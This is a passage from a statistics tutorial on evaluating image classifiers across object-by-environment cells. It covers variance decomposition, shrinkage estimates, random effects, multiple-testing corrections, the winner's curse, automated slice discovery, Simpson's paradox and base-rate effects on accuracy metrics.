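slope × factor's standard deviation / margin's standard deviation.

The slope describes the classifier, but the factor's standard deviation depends on the range the tester chose. For values spread evenly over a range of width W, the standard deviation is W/√12.

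In MAPS, every object fits inside a sphere of radius 0.5, and the camera's distance ranges from 1 to 8. Suppose the classifier's margin falls by one unit for each unit of distance, and all the other factors together contribute a variance of 1. Over the full range, distance contributes 7²/12, or about 4.1, which is 80% of the total variance. If the camera stayed between 1 and 3, distance would contribute only 2²/12, or about 0.33, and its share would drop to 25% even though the classifier is the same.

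The real relation is unlikely to be a straight line. At a distance of 8, the far end of the range, an object covers roughly 1/64 of the area it covers at a distance of 1. In half of the images, the camera is more than 4.5 units away. Distance therefore matters most partly because classifiers have trouble with very small objects.

Elevation's contribution to the variance depends even more on the range of angles tested, which in MAPS includes views from directly above and directly below. If the margin falls with the square of the angle from a frontal view, halving the range cuts that contribution to a sixteenth. A tester whose users photograph mugs on tables could leave out the views from below, and elevation might then no longer be among the largest contributors.

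MAPS also can't show whether camera position matters more than surroundings, because its plain coloured backgrounds have no railings, shadows or other objects. 3DB used full panoramic scenes and found a fivefold difference in average accuracy between two of them. *Frozen Scenes, Shifting Winners* (2026), which tests programs that score how well a rendered object matches a written description, has a similar limitation. Moving the camera from a top-down view to eye level changed one program's score by 168%, while changing the background changed scores by only about 10%. The background effect was small partly because the new background left the image unchanged in 13% of the top-down scenes.

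In the invented table, leaving out a single row or column is enough to change the ranking.

| Cells included | Objects' share (%) | Environments' share (%) | Remainder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 61 | 25 | 14 |
| Without Pier | 80 | 6 | 15 |
| Without Mug | 23 | 52 | 25 |

The object seems to matter more than twice as much as the environment when Mug is in the table, but less than half as much when Mug is left out. A figure such as "environments explain 25% of the variation" therefore depends on which objects and environments were chosen, as well as on the classifier.

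Galella and colleagues present MAPS as a way to compare classifiers under the same conditions, not to measure absolute robustness in use. The comparison between ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet is fair in this sense, because both were tested on the same scenes. To rank the factors for a particular use, a tester should test the ranges that occur in that use. It also helps to report each effect between two stated values, such as the points lost when the camera moves from one metre to three, because that figure doesn't change when someone else tests a wider range.

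### Using main effects to estimate small cells

Main effects can also improve the estimate for a cell with few images. If a classifier does well on sofas in general and poorly in snow in general, we can use both facts to estimate its accuracy on sofas in snow. Herlihy and colleagues use this idea in *structured regression*, a form of shrinkage that moves a cell's estimate towards a prediction from related cells instead of a single average.

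Applied to objects and environments, the estimate for a cell is

constant + object's term + environment's term + cell's own term.

The terms for individual cells let the method reproduce any interaction. Without a restriction it would simply return the measured accuracies, noise included. The method therefore chooses the terms that minimise

sum of (estimate − measured accuracy)² / sampling variance + λ × sum of the terms' absolute sizes.

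The first part pulls the estimates towards the data, most strongly in cells with many images. The second part, known as the *lasso*, penalises the size of every term except the constant and sets many terms to exactly zero. A cell gets its own term only if its data differ enough from what the main effects predict to outweigh the penalty. With λ at zero, the estimates are the raw accuracies, and with a very large λ, every cell gets the same estimate. The method chooses λ by cross-validation, fitting the terms to part of the data and checking the estimates on the rest.

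Herlihy and colleagues tested this on a program that predicts whether diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days. They treated its performance on all 73,988 admissions in their records as its true performance. They then drew 20 samples of 5,000 admissions and divided each sample by race, age and gender into 32 groups. Nearly half of the groups had fewer than 25 patients.

For six measures, including accuracy, the structured estimates were on average much closer to the true values than the raw ones, especially in groups of up to 25. Their confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Two simpler shrinkage methods gave similarly accurate estimates, though structured regression tended to do best in the small groups. It also has the advantage of providing confidence intervals and can include further information about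 each group, such as earlier hospital visits.

*SureMap* (2024) introduces a later method and reports significantly smaller errors than structured regression on the diabetes data and on Adult, a set of census records. The gains were largest in small groups. On speech recordings from the Common Voice collection, the method beat structured regression only at some sample sizes. With extremely little speech data, giving every group the same average worked best.

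A tester can also check whether the table needs interactions by fitting the additive model and one with interactions, then testing whether the second reduces the error by more than chance would. Herlihy and colleagues tried this on artificial results with a known structure. The test detected an interaction between age and race when there was one (p = 0.002), and found no significant evidence of one when the two effects simply added up (p = 0.089). But it also indicated an interaction between age and race when the results depended only on the patients' number of diagnoses, with a p-value that rounds to 0.000. Because other differences between the cells can produce a significant result, it makes sense to look for them before blaming the combination.

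They also advise against interpreting the individual lasso terms, which varied too much in their preliminary experiments. In an object-by-environment table, then, a zero term for Orange in Mountain wouldn't prove that the two don't interact.

### From seven objects to objects in general

Averaged over the seven objects, the classifier's accuracy is 37.9 points lower in Pier than in Yard. The precision of this estimate depends on what the tester wants to claim.

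If the claim is about these seven objects, the only uncertainty comes from the choice of images. The standard error is 2.2 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 34 to 42. If the claim is about objects in general, the interval must also allow for the choice of objects. The seven losses have a standard deviation of 17.9 points, so the standard error of their average is 17.9/√7, or 6.8. A sample of seven requires a multiplier of 2.45 instead of 1.96, so the interval runs from about 21 to 54.

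Statisticians say that the first calculation treats the objects as *fixed effects* and the second as *random effects*. The second regards each object's loss as the sum of three parts:

loss = average loss for all such objects + the object's own departure + sampling error.

More images reduce only the last part. Even with unlimited images of these seven objects, the standard error would still be about 6.4 points. Testing 14 objects with 100 images per cell would reduce it to about 4.8, if the new objects varied as much as the old ones. The objects' departures are their interactions with the two environments, so a tester needs more objects when the effect of an environment varies more between objects.

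Ignoring this can produce interactions that aren't there. Herlihy and colleagues analysed the error rates of five speech-recognition systems on 4,282 recordings from 105 people. When they treated every recording as independent, they found a significant interaction between the speaker's race and gender (p < 0.001). When they averaged each person's error rates first, race and gender still mattered separately, but there was no longer good evidence of an interaction. They add that this doesn't prove there is none. Images of one 3D orange are grouped in the same way as recordings of one speaker.

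In a larger study, a tester can fit the fixed and random parts together in a *mixed model*, usually on the log-odds scale. *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction* (2025), which tests whether models can tell where a person is looking, fits one with random effects for the stimulus, the prompt wording and the objects in the scene. With these effects included, GPT-5.2 still did significantly worse when the objects were closer together.

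Random effects also apply to environments. A tester needs more than one pier to make a claim about piers in general. 3DB has only one, "gray pier", so its results can only support claims about that particular pier, however many objects the tester places there.

The calculation assumes that the tested objects resemble a random sample of the objects the claim covers. Testers usually take whatever 3D models they can find, and the invented table has two citrus fruits among its seven objects. If the classifier rarely sees fruit in actual use, the average loss of 37.9 points is probably too high, and the random-effects interval doesn't correct for that. The tester should first decide which objects the claim covers, then draw from them at random where possible.

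## Checking many cells without false alarms

Orange's 22% accuracy in Mountain is too low to be explained by chance, but most low cells are less extreme. A tester who looks through a whole table will usually find a few cells that are low only because of which images were sampled.

The usual tool for judging a single cell is the *p-value*, the probability of a gap at least as large as the measured one if there were no real difference. Testing at the 5% level means raising an alarm whenever the p-value is 0.05 or less, so a cell with no real difference has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If none of the 35 cells in the invented table really differed, the expected number of false alarms would be 35 × 0.05 = 1.75, and the chance of at least one would be

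1 − 0.95³⁵ ≈ 83%.

For the 320 cells of 3DB's table, the expected number of false alarms is 16. These expected numbers don't depend on how the cells are related, but the 83% figure assumes independent tests. If the tester uses the same poses in every cell, one unlucky set of poses can affect many cells at once, so false alarms tend to occur together.

### Why the worst cell looks worse than it is

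Suppose a classifier has a true accuracy of 60% on an object in each of 20 environments, and the tester uses 100 images per cell. The standard error is 4.9 points. The lowest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, so the lowest cell should come out at about

60 − 1.87 × 4.9 ≈ 51%.

That environment scored lowest only because it happened to get the hardest images, and its accuracy on 100 fresh images would average 60%. The lowest accuracy among 320 such cells would average about 46%. With only 10 images per cell, the lowest among just 20 cells would average about 31%.

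Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*, because they usually study it for the best candidate. In *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, Zrnic and Fithian (2024) point out that the model with the best test result tends to look better than it is, and that standard measures of uncertainty are invalid for a model chosen this way. Similarly, the worst cell tends to look worse than it is. In the example with 20 cells, the ordinary 95% interval around the lowest measured accuracy contains that cell's true accuracy only about 60% of the time.

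The winner's curse affects the reported number more than the choice of cell. *Valuing Winners* (2026) notes that the loss from picking the wrong option depends only on which option one picks, not on its estimate. So if all cells have the same number of images, their raw accuracies are a reasonable guide to which cell to investigate first.

The exaggeration is also small when one cell is far worse than the rest. If the true accuracy were 30% in one environment and 60% in the other 19, the bad one would nearly always have the lowest measured accuracy, and that measurement would be about right on average. Orange in Mountain is closer to this case.

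### Holm's correction and the false discovery rate

Suppose the tester renders another object, a kettle, in 20 environments with 100 images each, and the classifier gets 60% right overall. For each environment, the tester tests whether accuracy is lower there than in the other 19. Five environments have p-values below 0.05.

| Environment | Accuracy (%) | p-value | Holm's limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
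|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cellar | 38 | 0.000002 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Garage | 44 | 0.0004 | 0.0026 | 0.0050 |
| Attic | 47 | 0.0032 | 0.0028 | 0.0075 |
| Beach | 50 | 0.018 | 0.0029 | 0.0100 |
| Kitchen | 51 | 0.030 | 0.0031 | 0.0125 |

The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 5% limit by the number of tests, here 20, which gives a limit of 0.0025 for every cell. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. *Holm's correction* gives the same guarantee and is slightly less strict. The tester compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first one above its limit. The p-values for Cellar and Garage are below their limits, but Attic's is not, so the tester stops there.

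The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* instead controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged cells. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most k × 0.05/20, then flags the k cells with the smallest p-values. Here it also flags Attic. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses the same procedure to flag subgroups on which a model performs differently.

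The 5% false discovery rate is an average over all flagged cells. Attic has the weakest evidence of the three, so its own chance of being a false alarm may be higher than 5%. The procedure assumes that the tests are independent or positively related. It is sensible for choosing which cells to investigate, but Holm's correction is better suited to a published claim about a particular cell.

A *permutation test* can make the correction without a formula. The tester shuffles all 2,000 right and wrong answers among the 20 environments, records the lowest accuracy in any environment, and repeats this thousands of times. In about 5% of shuffles, at least one environment scores 46% or less, so Cellar and Garage again pass and Attic does not. If every environment has the same poses, the tester should shuffle the answers separately within each pose, so that hard poses stay hard in every environment.

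### Confirming on a second batch

Correction limits false alarms, but *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, warns that the effects still selected as discoveries tend to be overestimated. It recommends confirming their size on new data or shrinking the estimates. It cites an analysis of 23,551 medical trials. Among those with p-values from 0.001 to 0.05, about one in ten of the 95% intervals missed the true effect, twice the intended 5%.

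New data is easy to get when the images are rendered, so the tester can use a loose rule on the first batch, keep all five kettle environments, and render 400 new images for each. Before rendering them, the tester decides to test whether accuracy in each environment is below 60%, with Holm's correction for five tests instead of 20. At 3DB's 15 seconds per image, the 2,000 images take about eight hours.

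| Environment | First batch, 100 images (%) | Second batch, 400 images (%) | p-value in second batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cellar | 38 | 41 | below 0.0001 |
| Garage | 44 | 51 | 0.0001 |
| Attic | 47 | 53 | 0.002 |
| Beach | 50 | 59 | 0.34 |
| Kitchen | 51 | 61 | 0.66 |

All five accuracies rise, by seven points on average. Beach and Kitchen are back near 60%, so there is no longer reason to suspect them. Attic, which Holm's correction rejected in the first batch, now passes easily. The tester should report only the second-batch figures for all five environments, because pooling the two batches would bring back some of the exaggeration.

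The second batch needs new images, with new random poses drawn from the same ranges. Repeating a grid search in 3DB with unchanged settings would produce the same poses, and a classifier that gives the same answer to the same picture would repeat its errors. Even with new poses, the batch confirms a weakness only for this 3D kettle.

The number of images also has to be fixed beforehand, because adding a few more whenever a result is nearly significant, and stopping once it is, makes false alarms more likely. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* simulates this for two groups with no real difference, testing after every 10 people per group up to 1,000. Stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 gave a false alarm in 37.6% of simulated studies, compared with 5.1% for a single test at the end.

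A different statistic, the *e-value*, allows unlimited checking but detects real differences less often at a given sample size. Among studies with a real difference, it had detected the difference in only 17–21% by the time they reached 200 people per group, while an ordinary test planned for that size would have detected it in 52%.

A tester using found photographs can set some of them aside before looking at any results. This works for large cells, but halving OOD-CV-v2's 12 photographs of sofas in unusual weather would leave only six in each batch.

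### How meval tests subgroups

Comparing every pair of cells would take 595 tests for the invented table and 51,040 for 3DB's. Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox *meval* uses only one test per cell, comparing each subgroup with a *complementary group* that differs from it on every attribute. For women under 25, the complementary group is people who are not women and are 25 or older. For Orange in Mountain, it is the other six objects in the other four environments, where the classifier is right 58% of the time.

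A cell's accuracy can differ significantly from its complementary group's because of the object alone, as with Mug in Yard (20% against 64%). The tester still needs the residuals to judge whether the combination itself has an effect.

Sutariya and Petersen get the p-values from a permutation test described in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2020). The basic version pools the images from two groups, repeatedly shuffles their group labels, and counts how often the shuffled accuracy gap is at least as large as the real one. For Drill's 70% in Yard and 66% in Field, about 65% of shuffles produce a gap of four points or more, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

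The basic shuffling test can raise too many false alarms for measures other than plain accuracy. DiCiccio and colleagues simulated a program that misses 10% of positive cases in both of two groups. Each group had 200 cases, but about 160 were positive in one group and 40 in the other. At the 5% level, the test raised a false alarm 12.2% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Shuffling gives each group about 100 positive cases, and the gap between the two miss rates varies less with that even split than it does in the real groups. An ordinary gap therefore looks unusually large.

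The remedy is to *studentise* the gap by dividing it by its estimated standard error, both for the real groups and after each shuffle. This reduced false alarms to 4.9%. The basic test is already valid for a cell's accuracy on independent images, as DiCiccio and colleagues point out for simple proportions. meval studentises because it handles many different measures.

meval then applies Holm's correction, which affects how many shuffles the tester needs. DiCiccio and colleagues used 1,000 per test, and so few cannot reliably establish a p-value much below 0.001. With 320 cells, Holm's first limit is 0.00016, so the tester needs at least 6,400 shuffles for each cell, and preferably several times that.

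Sutariya and Petersen also warn against choosing which subgroups to test after looking at the results, called *HARKing* ("hypothesizing after the results are known"). Someone who notices Lemon's 60% in Hall and then tests only that cell has in effect searched all 35 cells, so a 5% limit is much too lenient. Other decisions can have the same effect, such as merging Hall and Pier into "dark places" because both scores are low. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends fixing the measures and cutoffs before running the test and reporting every configuration tried.

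meval tests all subgroups above a minimum size, which removes the choice of what to test. But it selects the subgroups to display by ranking them on both the p-value and the size of the gap. The displayed gaps will therefore tend to be exaggerated, even where Holm's correction has kept the false alarms under control.

### What strict correction misses

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* also measures the downside of correction by simulating studies with 20 outcomes and two groups of 100 people, where the groups really differ on three of the outcomes.

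| Rule | Real differences found, out of 3 | Chance of any false alarm (%) | False alarms among findings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 2.43 | 58.3 | 21.8 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 1.54 | 10.9 | 4.2 |
| Holm | 1.29 | 4.5 | 2.3 |

Holm's correction missed more than half of the real differences, and Benjamini–Hochberg nearly half. Larger tables lead to more misses. Suppose a classifier's true accuracy is 50% in one cell and 60% elsewhere, with 100 images per cell. An uncorrected test detects the weak cell about 60% of the time. With Holm's first limit, the detection rate drops to about 20% in a table of 20 cells and 5% in one of 320.

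Weaknesses are hardest to detect in small cells. With 20 images in each of 20 cells, Holm's first limit flags a cell only if the classifier gets at most five images right. If its true accuracy in that cell were 30%, half its usual rate, the test would miss the weakness more than half the time. With 10 images in each of 320 cells, even nine errors out of ten would not be enough to flag a cell.

A cell that raises no alarm may still be a serious weakness. In *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, a testing protocol for self-driving cars, Hüger (2026) recommends reporting the result for a condition with few examples anyway, and stating that the evidence is weak. In his trial on pedestrian detection, only 0.2% of the 1,000 frames were tagged as night scenes.

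For rendered images, a loose first screen followed by a test on a fresh batch is usually better than strict correction on a single batch. Checking the false alarms takes some extra rendering time, but a weakness that the first screen misses isn't tested again. The tester can also add images to cells where an error would be dangerous, as long as that decision doesn't depend on the cells' first results.

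### Slices that a program finds

Some programs search for weak slices without a predefined table of objects and environments. They can check far more conditions than a person would, which further raises the risk of mistaking chance errors for real weaknesses.

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks for conditions under which programs that locate objects in pictures make more errors. Language and vision models propose conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A vision-language model then scores how well each object in the data fits the description. GH-ESD keeps a condition only if errors become more common as the fit improves.

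GH-ESD measures this trend by sorting the well-fitting objects by score and fitting a line within each of many overlapping windows. It keeps the condition if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2. This has the same problem as picking the worst cell, because the maximum of many noisy slopes tends to be too high, especially when a window may contain as few as five objects. Zhang and colleagues also tried a rank correlation with a significance test. It did about as well, with an F1 score of 0.78 against 0.77 for the steepest slope, and its results were stable under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

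The trend check improved F1 by 3.7% on average compared with flagging slices with high error rates. The benchmark for this comparison has 21 object-detection slices that experts defined from real errors. However, Zhang and colleagues replaced the detectors' output with the correct answer for every object outside those slices. This removes the scattered errors that a search might mistake for a pattern, so the benchmark provides little evidence about how often GH-ESD would raise false alarms on ordinary data.

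The paper's main text doesn't describe a second sample reserved for confirmation, but it checks one slice indirectly. Retraining a detector with extra weight on partly hidden bicycles raised its average precision on bicycles from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 for ordinary retraining. This suggests the slice reflects a real weakness, though part of the gain may come from the different training method.

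Konforti and colleagues designed CB-SLICE for models that first predict features, such as a bird's size, and then use them to predict the label. CB-SLICE takes only the images that the model got wrong and groups them into slices by their predicted features. Every slice therefore has an error rate of 100%, which can't be used to estimate how often the model fails on all images of that kind. For example, landbirds photographed over water are one of the known problem groups in the tests, yet the model classifies about 80% of them correctly.

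CB-SLICE ranks slices without a significance test. It scores them by how similar their images are and how consistently the model gives the same wrong label, and it penalizes very small slices. Konforti and colleagues checked the method on four datasets with known problem groups. They matched each group to the discovered slice that fitted it best, and on average 78–100% of that slice's ten most typical images belonged to the group. Across all the images in the matched slices, the figure was 66–95%. These results show that CB-SLICE can recover known problems, but they don't show how many of its other slices are real problems.

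Konforti and colleagues judged the slices that matched no known group by inspection alone. In one slice of handwritten digit pairs, the model read a 3 on the right as a 2. A tester could check this pattern by collecting new pairs with a 3 on the right, without selecting for errors, and comparing the model's error rate on them with its rate on other new pairs.

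## How averages mislead

In the invented table, Hall and Mountain both average 60%, compared with 72.9% for Yard, but their losses on individual objects are quite different. A tester who saw only the averages would think the two places hurt accuracy equally.

| Object | Loss from Yard to Hall (points) | Loss from Yard to Mountain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | 6 | 2 |
| Orange | 18 | 66 |
| Lemon | 26 | 6 |
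| Shoe | 8 | 4 |
| Drill | 10 | 4 |
| Teapot | 10 | 4 |
| Mug | 12 | 4 |
| **Total** | **90** | **90** |

Orange accounts for 73% of the loss in Mountain, while no object accounts for more than 29% of the loss in Hall. Without Orange, Mountain averages 66.3%, four points below Yard, but Hall averages 58.3%, 12 points below Yard.

A fix for Hall would therefore have to help all seven objects, while a fix for oranges alone could recover most of the accuracy lost in Mountain. A user who never photographs oranges could consider Mountain nearly as safe as Yard.

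An average depends only on the total, so any set of losses that adds up to 90 points gives the same 60%. The medians and residuals show the difference. A tester with room for only one average per environment can at least add the largest loss and name the object where it occurs.

### When the mix of objects reverses a comparison

The classifier does better in Yard than in Hall on both Ball and Mug. Suppose a tester uses found photographs, and most of those from yards show mugs while most of those from halls show balls.

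| Environment | Mugs right | Balls right | All images right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yard | 180 of 900 (20%) | 92 of 100 (92%) | 272 of 1,000 (27.2%) |
| Hall | 8 of 100 (8%) | 774 of 900 (86%) | 782 of 1,000 (78.2%) |

Hall's average accuracy is now far higher, although the classifier does worse there on both objects. This is an example of *Simpson's paradox*, where a difference that holds within every group reverses in the pooled data.

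The tester can split the 51-point gap into a part due to the objects and a part due to the places. Averaged over the two places, accuracy is 14% on mugs and 89% on balls. The share of mugs is 80 percentage points higher in Yard, and the share of balls is 80 points lower, which changes Yard's accuracy relative to Hall's by

0.8 × 14 − 0.8 × 89 = −60 points.

With half mugs and half balls in both places, Yard's advantage of 12 points on mugs and six on balls would give it a lead of

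0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 6 = +9 points.

The two parts add up to −51, and only the 9 points reflect a difference between the places.

A much smaller imbalance can also reverse the comparison. If mugs appear in 10% of the images in Hall and 20% of those in Yard, Yard scores 77.6% overall and Hall scores 78.2%. The classifier's accuracy differs by more than 70 points between the two objects but by at most 12 between the two places, so a small difference in the mix of objects can outweigh the effect of the place.

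To avoid the problem, the tester can calculate accuracy for each object and then combine the results using the same weights in both places. Accuracy is then higher in the yard, whichever weights are used. If the test set has the same number of images for every combination of object and place, the overall averages already use the same weights. A collection of found photographs such as OOD-CV-v2 usually isn't balanced in this way.

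This correction works only for factors that the tester has recorded. If people photograph mugs from further away in yards than in halls, comparing only mugs still mixes the effects of place and distance.

### Which weights to use

A *micro-average* counts every image equally, and a *macro-average* counts every cell equally. In the example with mugs and balls, Hall has the higher micro-average (78.2%, compared with 27.2% for Yard), but Yard has the higher macro-average (56%, compared with 47% for Hall). Over all 2,000 images, the micro-average is 52.7% and the macro-average is 51.5%, so the two averages can be close overall even when they rank the environments differently.

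Macro-averages are better for diagnosis, because having more photographs doesn't give an object more weight. But they still depend on what the tester put in the table. Adding a second pier on which the classifier did exactly as badly as on the first would lower the macro-average of the full invented table from 59.6% to 55.5%, even though the classifier hadn't changed.

Macro-averages can also be noisy. Suppose one cell has 988 images and another has 12, and the classifier gets about half right in each. The standard error is 1.6 points for the micro-average but 7.3 points for the macro-average, because the macro-average gives half its weight to the 12 images.

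To predict performance in use, the tester should weight each cell by its share of the images that users will submit:

expected accuracy = sum of (cell's share in use × cell's accuracy).

If 70% of a user's images come from Yard, 20% from Hall and 10% from Pier, with all seven objects equally common in each, the classifier should get about 66.5% right. If the test images are a random sample from actual use, their micro-average already estimates this figure.

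The 27.2% accuracy for Yard can therefore be a correct forecast. If nine out of ten objects that people photograph in yards really are mugs, users there will get wrong labels nearly three-quarters of the time. The errors would still be due to the large share of mugs rather than the yard setting.

### A trend across models that reverses in a subset

Averages can also mislead a tester choosing between classifiers. Suppose a new classifier's average accuracy is 10 points higher in four of the invented environments and 15 points lower in Pier. Its overall average is 5 points higher, but anyone who works on the pier would be better off with the old classifier.

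Researchers have often found that models that are more accurate on data like their training data (*in-distribution* data) are also more accurate on data from a new source (*out-of-distribution* data), a pattern called *accuracy on the line*. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for parts of the new data where this pattern reverses. They suspected that models with higher in-distribution accuracy sometimes rely more on a *spurious correlation*, a clue that works in the training data and fails elsewhere.

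Their method, OODSelect, has four steps:

1. The researchers train between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset on the same data, varying the architecture, the pretraining and other settings.
2. They measure each model's in-distribution accuracy and record which of the new examples it gets right.
3. A program searches for a subset of a chosen size on which the models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse.
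4. The researchers check whether the reversal also appears in models that the search did not use.

The search minimises the correlation across models between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the subset. A correlation of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising line, and −1 means a falling line. Before calculating it, the program transforms the accuracies to stretch out differences near 0% and 100%. There are far too many subsets to try them all, so the program gives every example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually to reduce

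correlation + λ × (S − sum of the weights)²,

where S is the chosen size of the subset. The second term penalises weights that don't add up to S, and λ controls how strict the penalty is.

Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models for the search, 20% to tune it and 20% for the results below. They counted a trend as reversed if the correlation was −0.3 or lower. The table gives the largest reversed subset they list for each source of new data. Its last column gives the *rank correlation*, which uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme ones affect it less.

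| New data | Examples | Correlation on all examples | Largest reversed subset | Correlation in subset | Rank correlation in subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments (toxic or not) | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | +0.28 |
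| Photographs of objects (VLCS) | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife cameras (Terra Incognita) | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches of objects (PACS) | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | +0.35 |

The wildlife subsets include infrared images and images of partly hidden bobcats. The images left out look more like the training data, with bobcats in daylight in the middle of the frame. Backgrounds and lighting may therefore affect accuracy, as in an object-by-environment table.

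### Could the selection create the reversal?

A program that searches thousands of images for a falling trend will probably find one by chance, at least among the models used in the search. The main safeguard is to test the selected images on other models. If the images had only matched quirks of the first group of models, the trend should have disappeared in the second.

In other checks by Salaudeen and colleagues, random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. Small subsets of the images that most models got wrong usually had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't seem to produce the reversal. For chest X-rays, the trend also reversed, though more weakly, when the search and the final test used different families of architecture. Subsets of different sizes overlapped more than random ones would.

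The chest X-rays are the most convincing case. In a subset of 30,000 images, 42% of the new data, both the ordinary and the rank correlation were −0.99. But for the sketches and hospital 5, the rank correlation was positive in the largest reversed subset, so a few extreme models may explain the negative ordinary correlation. Salaudeen and colleagues write that their conclusions don't change when they use ranks, but these two results don't support that.

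The OODSelect evaluation held out models rather than images. Its results therefore show that new models tend to repeat the pattern on the selected images, but not how often it would occur in fresh images from the same hospital. OODSelect also gives no rule for finding similar images. When the researchers compared patient records for the chest X-rays, they found that the label "Pleural Other" applied to 68% of the selected images and 61% of all images, a difference too small to identify the subset.

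The size of a subset can also exaggerate the problem, because a correlation doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost. For example, a weaker model might get 60% of 1,000 images right and a stronger one 40%. If the program adds 9,000 images that both models get right, their accuracies become 96% and 94%. The trend still falls across the whole subset of 10,000, although both models get nine-tenths of it right.

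Wrong labels in the test data are another possible cause. In a task with two answers, a model's measured accuracy on wrongly labelled images is 100% minus its true accuracy, so better models score worse on these images. The check with the most misclassified images doesn't rule this out, because some models may have matched the wrong labels by mistake.

Wrong labels in the training data can also reverse the trend. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes experiments with coloured handwritten digits, in which a spurious correlation was weaker in the new data. Models with higher in-distribution accuracy did better on the new data when few training labels were wrong, but worse when many were. In another experiment, the trend stayed positive if training stopped before the models had fitted the wrong labels.

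Press coverage overstated these results. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes one of the paper's researchers saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". A correlation of −0.3 doesn't mean that the best model comes last, and in the 6% case the models still tended to rank in their usual order. The conference abstract by Salaudeen and colleagues is more careful, saying that the positive trend "can be" a product of pooling dissimilar examples.

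The reversal also depends on how the models were trained. When Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models without training them on the tasks, accuracy on the selected image subsets rose with in-distribution accuracy (correlations from 0.62 to 1.00). They warn against treating this as evidence of robustness, because either neither part of the data resembled the models' training data in the usual sense, or the models may have already seen both parts.

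*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that benchmarks with a strong positive trend lack the harmful changes in spurious correlations that they are supposed to test. If so, that trend is a poor reason to trust the model with the best average accuracy in a new place. To check a choice between two models, a tester needs only to run both on the same images and compare their accuracy in every cell.

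### When the metric creates the gap

A gap between two groups can also come from how the tester measures performance. Sutariya and Petersen tested their toolbox on a program that separates malignant from benign skin lesions. Accuracy differed significantly between groups of patients, but they attributed the difference mainly to how common malignant lesions were in each group.

*Sensitivity* is the share of malignant lesions that the program flags, and *specificity* is the share of benign lesions that it correctly leaves alone. The *base rate* is the share of lesions that are malignant. Then

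accuracy = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × specificity.

Suppose the program has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90% for everyone. Its accuracy is 89.4% in a group where 2% of lesions are malignant and 84% in a group where 20% are. The program is equally likely to classify a malignant lesion correctly in both groups, and the same is true of a benign lesion, but a tester who compared only the accuracies might conclude that it works less well for the second group.

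The *area under the ROC curve* (AUROC) doesn't depend on the base rate. A program of this kind gives every image a score and flags those above a threshold. With a lower threshold, it catches more malignant lesions but also flags more benign ones. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the share of benign lesions flagged at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random malignant lesion gets a higher score than a random benign one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

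Sutariya and Petersen found no significant differences in AUROC between the groups. This doesn't prove that the program works equally well for all of them, and for some groups the toolbox could not calculate an interval.

Other common measures have similar problems. *Precision*, the share of flagged cases that really are positive, depends heavily on the base rate. A classifier with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% has a precision of 89% when half the cases are positive and 47% when a tenth are. The *expected calibration error*, which measures how far a classifier's stated confidence is from its actual accuracy, depends on the number of test images, so Sutariya and Petersen warn against using it to compare groups of different sizes.

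Their other case is a program that reads chest X-rays. One of its labels is "No finding", which means the image shows no disease. Specificity for this label is the share of patients with a finding to whom the program doesn't give the label. This specificity differed significantly between racial groups, but AUROC did not. White and Black patients had similar ROC curves, but the same threshold put them at different points on those curves.

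An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose "No finding" scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 for sick patients and 1.5 for healthy patients, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. With a threshold of 0.75, specificity is 77%. In another group, every score is half a point higher, so more sick patients score above the threshold and specificity drops to 60%. AUROC is 0.86 in both groups, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which of two patients scores higher.

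The specificity gap still matters, because sick patients in one group would get a false all-clear more often. AUROC helps find the reason for the gap. If the program ranks patients equally well in both groups, the threshold and the scale of the scores are the first things to check, and more training on X-rays may not be necessary. But the test set had only 1,757 images across five racial groups, so a moderate difference in AUROC could have gone unnoticed.

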